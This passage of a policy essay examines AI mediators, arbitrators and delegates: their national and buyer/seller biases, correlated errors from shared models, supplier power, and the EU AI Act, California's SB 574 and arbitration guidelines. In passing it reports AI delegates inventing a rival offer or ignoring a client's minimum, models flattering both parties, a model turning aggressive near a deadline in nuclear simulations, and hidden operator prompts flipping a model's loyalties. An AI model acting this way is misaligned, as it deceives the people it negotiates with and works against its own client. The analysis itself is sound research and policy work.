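The developer's country matters less than one might expect. The American and Chinese models in PowerBench leaned the same way. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that developer, language and topic mattered about equally in questions about the United States and China. Every model they tested, including the American ones, was more favourable to China in Mandarin than in English. An AI mediator that spoke Mandarin to one delegation and English to the other might confirm what each already believed and leave them further apart.

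The leanings seem to come largely from companies' choices. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven models before and after post-training and concluded that the bias arises during post-training, not from the internet text that models learn from first. The model from the French company Mistral favoured France only after post-training, and only in French.

Whoever runs an AI mediator can also change its leanings. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) found in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* that simple instructions to be unbiased had little effect on how models judged disputed historical events. But they report on their project page that telling a model to be a patriot of a particular country could reverse its preference entirely. A government that hosted peace talks and supplied the software could add such an instruction without the other delegation ever seeing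 it.

Treating countries differently isn't always bias, however. In the nuclear scenarios described earlier, Jensen and colleagues found that models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' actual strategies. A quarter of the answers they reviewed for China, for instance, mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

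### When everyone uses the same model

Suppose a tenant's delegate, a landlord's delegate and the mediator each misread an unusual clause in one lease out of ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three misread it in one lease out of a thousand, but if they run on the same model, they may all misread it in one out of ten. Nobody objects in those cases, and the parties may take the systems' agreement as proof that the reading is right.

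AI delegates and a mediator built on the same model would share values as well as mistakes. Suppose the model tends to treat an even split as fair. An employee is owed $5,000 in wages, and the employer invents a reason to pay nothing. Both delegates and the mediator accept $2,500 as reasonable, so the employer gains $2,500 by lying. A stubborn human representative might have held out for the full amount.

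A model can favour one side of a negotiation even when both sides use it. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini consistently favoured buyers, while the smaller GPT-4.1-nano favoured sellers. If everyone in a market uses a model that favours buyers, sellers are at a disadvantage in every deal. Both models are old, and current ones may not lean the same way, but they may still favour one side.

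Switching to another company's model might not help much either, because models from competing companies can behave alike. All 24 models in PowerBench refused more often when users wanted help taking power from others than when users would take nothing from anyone. That shared tendency is harmless. How often the models make the same mistakes in disputes is a separate question, and it matters more to anyone relying on one model to catch another's errors.

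### A small tilt across a million disputes

Suppose a system handles a million disputes a year between a company and its customers, with an average of $5,000 at stake, and tilts each outcome by 2% in the company's favor. The customers lose $100 million a year in total, but the average loss is $100, which is too little for most people to notice and far too little to sue over.

Somebody with enough data could detect the tilt. If outcomes typically vary by about $1,500 between cases, a researcher would need roughly 3,500 comparable cases from each of two systems to have an 80% chance of detecting a $100 difference between them. The supplier has plenty of cases, and so does a large company that uses the system 50,000 times a year. But the company would have little reason to complain if the tilt gained it $100 per case, or $5 million a year.

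### Who supplies the systems

Dispute systems run by different organizations may rely on the same underlying models. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator runs on OpenAI's models, and so do the mediators that Bergen and Kraus, Hale and Gratch, and Yang and Nyarko built. Researchers often choose whichever model is convenient, so these examples don't measure OpenAI's market share. But a change in how OpenAI trained its models could have affected all four systems.

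According to Law360's *Arbitration Assoc. Wants Consumers' Monopoly Suit Tossed*, a proposed class action accuses the American Arbitration Association of monopolising consumer arbitration in the United States. The association has asked a federal court in Arizona to dismiss the case, arguing that the consumers want to hold it liable for contracts it never entered into.

A state can also be the supplier. China's Supreme People's Court runs a national online mediation platform, which gives one public body influence over how mediation works across the country. This can be an advantage, because a public platform doesn't need to keep the business of the companies that bring it the most cases. The danger is greatest when the state has an interest in the result. If a village is in dispute with a local government over land, an AI mediator on a state platform could press the villagers to accept less,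 and they may have no alternative. Even in disputes between neighbours, a government that wanted fewer lawsuits could set the software to favour any settlement over a court hearing.

Whoever trains the model also has power that equal access would not remove. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides use the most persuasive AI, its supplier can still influence the result by deciding which positions the model will argue for. For example, a tenants' union and a landlords' association could have the same subscription, but the model might refuse to make one side's best argument.

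### Are human mediators any less partial?

Human mediators are scarce too, and many have leanings of their own. Some depend on repeat business from insurers or large employers. In a small town, the only mediator may be related to many of the people in the dispute.

But suppose a thousand human mediators each handle 1,000 of the million disputes, and each tilts them by 2% towards either companies or customers, at random. The tilts would mostly cancel out, leaving a typical total of about $3 million instead of $100 million. The real total could be larger, because people often share prejudices, for instance against tenants who speak with an accent, and shared prejudices don't cancel out. So the case for using many different human mediators is stronger when their biases are personal than when the whole profession shares them.

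Open-weight models give people an alternative to the big suppliers. A city could download one, test it and keep using the same version, so no company could suddenly change how it behaved. Such models also make research possible. Bladon and Bent, for example, could make their comparison because they were able to examine the models before post-training. Openness also helps people who want to manipulate others. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small open model to be about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o from 2024.

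The best argument for software is still that people can measure its bias by rerunning cases with only the names, nationalities or languages changed. An operator could do this with 500 old cases. Comparing different disputes would take far more cases, because they also differ in other ways.

Some comparisons, though, need a standard of fairness, which can be controversial. Choi, Choi and Jang based theirs on countries' votes on failed resolutions, counting a vote against twice as much as a vote in favour before other adjustments. China abstained often and ranks first of the five on human rights, so a model that ranks it lower counts as biased against China. Many governments would reject that standard, and China would presumably reject theirs. Two companies arguing over an invoice have an easier task because they need only agree that the answer shouldn't depend on which company is which.

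## Rules in force and rules proposed

Two companies disputing an unpaid invoice can choose their own test of fairness. Most other people depend on rules others wrote, and as of December 2026 those rules are patchy. A new California statute and several sets of professional guidelines apply to arbitrators. A European law covers some dispute systems, but its main duties don't apply to them yet. There are only voluntary principles for peace talks and government promises for nuclear crises.

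### Which conflicts people may hand over

Few rules bar AI from a whole kind of conflict, but California has done so in one small area. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists a new law requiring public comments at local government meetings to come from real people, not AI bots. A resident's AI delegate could still draft a complaint about a noisy bar, but presumably couldn't deliver it to the council.

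CMI, a Finnish foundation that mediates in armed conflicts, set broader limits for itself when it adopted ten principles in March 2026. Under its *Principles for the responsible use of artificial intelligence in peacemaking*, AI may "support, not determine" people's dialogue, analysis and decisions, but may never replace meeting in person. These rules exclude an AI arbitrator in a peace process, and probably an AI mediator that runs the talks by itself. CMI also promises to seek the informed consent of the people involved and to stop using AI where it no longer helps.

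The foundation's digital peacemaking officer, Michele Giovanardi, said at the launch that the principles are "not a call to slow down" and that peacemakers who only list what AI shouldn't do will fall behind (CMI 2026). The principles bind only CMI. They set no test that a tool must pass, and they name nobody a village could complain to.

In *Leveraging AI in peace processes*, a framework published by Cambridge University Press, Wählisch and Kufus (2025) want organisers to ask whether AI belongs in a dialogue at all before they choose a tool. The answer depends on how many people will take part, whether they have internet access and the skills to use it, whom the format would exclude, and whether taking part could put anyone in danger. For example, even an excellent chatbot is a bad idea where an armed group monitors people's phones. The answer also depends on how much the AI does, since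 software that summarises people's answers has less influence than a bot that moderates their conversation.

Wählisch and Kufus's examples mostly involve gathering people's views. In 2020 the United Nations consulted hundreds of Yemeni civil society representatives, who gave their views on a ceasefire anonymously through the platform Remesh. The results informed the UN's mediators but were not binding. Wählisch and Kufus favour this sort of arrangement, in which AI processes the large volume of text and people lead the dialogue.

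The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a body of researchers, reviewed more than 600 articles and reached a similar conclusion. IPIE's *Artificial Intelligence for Peacebuilding* (2025) recommends guardrails against harms such as surveillance and disinformation, and identifies four promising uses: early warning, digital dialogue, crisis mapping and reducing polarisation online. AI does not propose the terms of a settlement in any of them. The agreement between CMI and the Cambridge framework carries less weight because both people who wrote the framework have advised CMI. Still, those who have run such dialogues seem to want AI to help them hear from more people, not to broker the settlement.

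Jensen and colleagues list the seven states that have said "in some form" that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two nuclear-armed states, Israel and North Korea, are not on the list.

In a paper for the 2022 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed only the need for human control over the decision itself. A president who ordered a strike because an AI adviser recommended it would fully comply with the 2024 statement. The 2022 promise also covers advice, but an officer who reads a model's assessment and passes it on is arguably "involved". Both are political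 statements, and neither lets anyone inspect another country's command system.

### What suppliers must test beforehand

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed requirements for testing. It puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems, which Annex III lists by use. Point 8(a) covers systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. It also covers systems "to be used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution" (settling disputes outside court). The Act's preamble, as excerpted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds the condition that the outcome must "produce legal effects for the parties".

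An arbitral award plainly meets that condition, and Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026) concludes that arbitration is covered. Mediation is harder to classify. A signed settlement is a contract, so it has legal effects, but an AI mediator that suggests trading a lower price for an earlier starting date isn't interpreting any law. An AI mediator that tells a parent what a court would probably decide comes much closer to interpreting the law.

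A supplier can't avoid high-risk classification by adding a human reviewer. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that classification depends only on a system's intended purpose, and that the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator would therefore almost certainly be high-risk if offered in the EU, however carefully human arbitrators reviewed its drafts.

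Systems are exempt if they do only a narrow procedural task, prepare for someone else's assessment, improve work a person has already finished, or detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions. A supplier can't qualify by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts, because the Commission would assess linked parts together, including AI agents that work as a team.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a Commission help page, shows where the lines fall, though nearly all its examples for point 8(a) are about courts:

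- Software that drafts decisions in small claims is high-risk, with no exemption.
- Software that builds a timeline from the evidence without evaluating it is not high-risk.
- Software that reads a judge's finished draft and points out factual questions it has missed can be exempt, as long as it doesn't suggest the answers.

The last example creates a useful incentive, because the Act makes life easier for suppliers whose software waits until the person has decided.

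Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test their data, write technical documentation, keep logs and register the system with the Commission. Organisations that use such a system must assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs and tell the authorities about serious risks. The tenant with the $8,000 minimum needed logs, but she would get them only from the mediation service, and only if point 8(a) covers that service. The law firm Cuatrecasas (2026) notes that the draft guidelines exclude tools that lawyers use for their own clients, because those lawyers do not act on behalf of a judicial authority. By the same reasoning, AI delegates are probably excluded too.

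Annex III also lists systems that assess emergency calls or decide the order in which ambulances and fire engines go out. This entry covers the dispatch software discussed earlier and is one of the few binding rules about AI in a crisis. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The amendment has been in force since 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the new date for systems in Annex III as 2 December 2027. One reason for the delay was that the Commission published its draft guidelines in May 2026, more than three months late. The guidelines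 are not binding, so a court could still classify systems differently.

### What arbitrators must disclose and decide for themselves

Arbitration bodies moved faster than legislators. The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center (SVAMC), the SCC Arbitration Institute in Stockholm, the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (CIArb) in London and the Vienna International Arbitral Centre (VIAC) all published guidance in 2024 or 2025. None of it has the force of law, although parties can agree to follow it.

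| Guidance | Should arbitrators disclose their own use of AI? | What they should not delegate |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMC (2024) | Not as a general rule; it depends on the case | Any part of their personal mandate, above all the decision |
| SCC (2024) | Encouraged if AI helped to interpret facts or law, or to apply the law | Any part of their decision-making mandate |
| CIArb (2025) | Encouraged to consult the parties about it | The decision, and any task that could influence one |
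| VIAC (2025) | At the arbitrator's discretion | The decision |

The arbitration guidelines all leave the decision to the arbitrator, but they differ on how much of the work counts as deciding. CIArb's guideline is the strictest. Taken literally, it would exclude AI from most legal research, since good research is supposed to influence the decision. The SCC's approach to disclosure is the most useful to the parties. Parties who learn during the case that an arbitrator is using AI to interpret the evidence can object then, instead of trying to prove it after they have lost.

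California's SB 574, signed in September 2026, turned some of this guidance into law. The Assembly passed it 75–0 and the Senate 39–0, and it should take effect on 1 January 2027.

The version that the California Assembly's privacy committee examined in July contained a longer list of rules for arbitrators, worded much like the SVAMC and CIArb texts. Legislators kept two. One is the ban on delegating any part of the decision-making process. The other, in the final text on GovBuddy, bars arbitrators from relying on AI-generated information "outside the record", meaning not in the case file, unless they tell the parties beforehand and, as far as practical, let them comment.

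Legislators dropped a rule against assuming that a source exists when an AI tool can't cite it in a way anyone can check, and another that would have made arbitrators responsible for every aspect of an award. They also dropped the ban on delegating tasks that could influence a decision. This seems to leave room for the American Arbitration Association's tool, though the committee's analysis makes that less certain. It describes the listed prohibitions as using "various synonyms" for delegating, most of which appear to fall under the basic ban. If so, delegating those tasks may still be prohibited.

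The rule about the record could be just as awkward for the association. If a California court treated the software's hidden analysis of the key issues as information outside the record, the parties would have to be told about it and, where practical, given a chance to comment. The association could reply that the analysis only summarizes documents the parties themselves submitted. Nobody has tested either argument in court.

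### How a losing party can challenge the result

SB 574 sets no penalty for an arbitrator who violates it. Reed Smith noted this about an early version, and the final section on arbitrators doesn't add a penalty. The losing party's main remedy would be to ask a court to set the award aside, perhaps on the ground that the arbitrator exceeded their powers by doing what the statute forbids.

To do that, the loser has to know that the arbitrator used AI, but the statute requires arbitrators to disclose only AI-generated information from outside the record. Lawyers must disclose their use of generative AI for every document they submit to a court. The July version of the bill would have made judges disclose their use too, but the final law only directs the state's Judicial Council to revisit its existing standard.

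The same law offers a second route, through complaints. California's State Bar, which regulates lawyers, is to run a voluntary certification programme for firms and individuals that arbitrate or mediate. The State Bar or an approved professional body will investigate complaints against certified providers. If one party to a mediation had no lawyer, investigators can demand records that confidentiality rules would otherwise protect, but they need consent for records covered by lawyer–client privilege. The records stay within the complaint process, and the State Bar can afterwards publish the name of a provider that broke the ethical rules.

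This is a good way to reconcile confidentiality with record-keeping. A tenant without a lawyer could have an investigator review what an AI mediator told each side without making the landlord's figures public. But a provider that fears such complaints can decline to be certified. The ethical standards were also written for human mediators, so it's unclear how an investigator would apply them to a model that flatters both parties.

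The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision with legal effects, if they believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Someone who lost an arbitration over a job might be able to use this right to find out what the software had drafted, but a company in a dispute over concrete probably couldn't.

### Who inspects the suppliers

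Rules about arbitrators and mediators can't reveal whether a model favours landlords or becomes aggressive near a deadline, so someone has to examine the model itself. Three proposals in the US Congress would give the federal government that job, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026.

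Their main targets are the most advanced models and the worst dangers, so they would reach dispute systems only indirectly:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A mediation service that built its product on an approved model would presumably need no approval of its own.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
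- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, sets no binding federal safety standards.

Evaluators embedded in a company could compare any of its models before and after post-training, which outsiders usually can't do. Bladon and Bent could make the comparison only with models whose earlier versions were available. But evaluators who are worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons may not spend much time checking whether a model favours buyers.

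The liability rule would change who pays in some disputes. If an AI delegate invented a rival offer and the other side lost money by believing it, the other side, as a third party, might have a claim against the model's developer. The tenant would be in a weaker position because her own delegate ignored her minimum.

### Three cases

The Quebec award that rested on invented authorities would have fallen under California's law on two grounds, because the judge found that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and because the invented cases came from outside the record. The SCC's guidance might have prevented the award if the arbitrator had followed it and told the parties what he was doing. The AI Act may well not have applied, because it classifies a system by the purpose its supplier intends, and if the arbitrator used a general chatbot, its supplier probably never meant it for deciding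 arbitrations. The court was able to annul the award under an old rule, for breach of procedure. New rules would have added a clearer prohibition and an earlier warning, but an arbitrator who hid his use of AI and cited real cases would probably escape all of them.

No rule described here covers the priest in Michoacán who asks a free chatbot how to approach a cartel. CMI's principles would apply only if CMI were advising him. The Cambridge framework is for people who organise dialogues, and he is just asking for advice. Point 8(a) of the EU's AI Act concerns legal disputes, and he lives in Mexico. Approval before release might catch a model that could help build a weapon, but probably not one that gives advice without establishing which cartel is involved. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule covers what a model does to third parties, and here the model only gives its own user bad advice.

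Developers could narrow this gap fairly easily. A short added instruction substantially raised the chatbots' scores in IFIT's tests, so developers could voluntarily adopt something like it and publish the results. A legal duty would be harder to write. Lawmakers would have to define good advice to a peacemaker, and experienced mediators disagree about what that is. A developer that feared liability might also have its model refuse to answer, which might make the priest safer or might mean he goes to the cartel without advice.

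None of these rules and proposals clearly covers an AI adviser that pushes a leader towards escalation. The seven governments' promises would not stop it, since a person still gives the order. The 2022 wording about "informing" decisions comes closest to covering it, and a government that took that wording seriously would require an independent check of the adviser's assessment before a leader saw it. The AI Act excludes military systems. Schiff's approval requirement could catch the adviser, but only if the regulator tested for this behaviour under realistic conditions. In Payne's simulations, GPT-5.2 was restrained until it had a deadline, so it would have passed a test without one. A military could also retrain or instruct an approved model in ways the regulator never saw.

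### Would strict rules deny people cheap justice?

A rule that protects people from bad AI arbitrators is no use to a tenant whose landlord keeps her $400 deposit if she can't afford any other kind of arbitrator. This objection is serious, and it applies to some rules much more than others.

Testing and paperwork cost about the same however many cases a system handles. If they cost $200,000 a year, a tenants' charity with 2,000 disputes a year would pay $100 per dispute, a quarter of the deposit, while a company with a million would pay 20 cents. Strict testing and paperwork requirements could therefore drive out the charity and leave the market to the largest suppliers, whose power is one of the reasons for having rules. A public body could avoid this by testing common systems once and letting small organisations rely on the results.

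Ten minutes of human review at $40 an hour adds less than $7 to each case, whether the provider is large or small. At that cost, California's ban on delegating the decision wouldn't price the tenant out, as long as ten minutes is enough for a person to make the decision rather than just sign off on it.

If it isn't enough, the ban becomes an obstacle. A service could still have AI propose a figure that either side can refuse, but a landlord who already holds the money gains by refusing. eBay found that it needed a final decision for this reason. The tenant needs a person or system that can bind the landlord, and California reserves that power for people.

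For disputes over small sums, a better rule might let software decide and give the loser a free rehearing by a person. If one loser in twenty asked for a rehearing and each cost $100, this would add $5 to the average dispute, slightly less than the cost of having a person review every case for ten minutes. At the same hourly rate, $100 would pay for two and a half hours on each appeal, and the person hearing it would know that somebody had already found something wrong.
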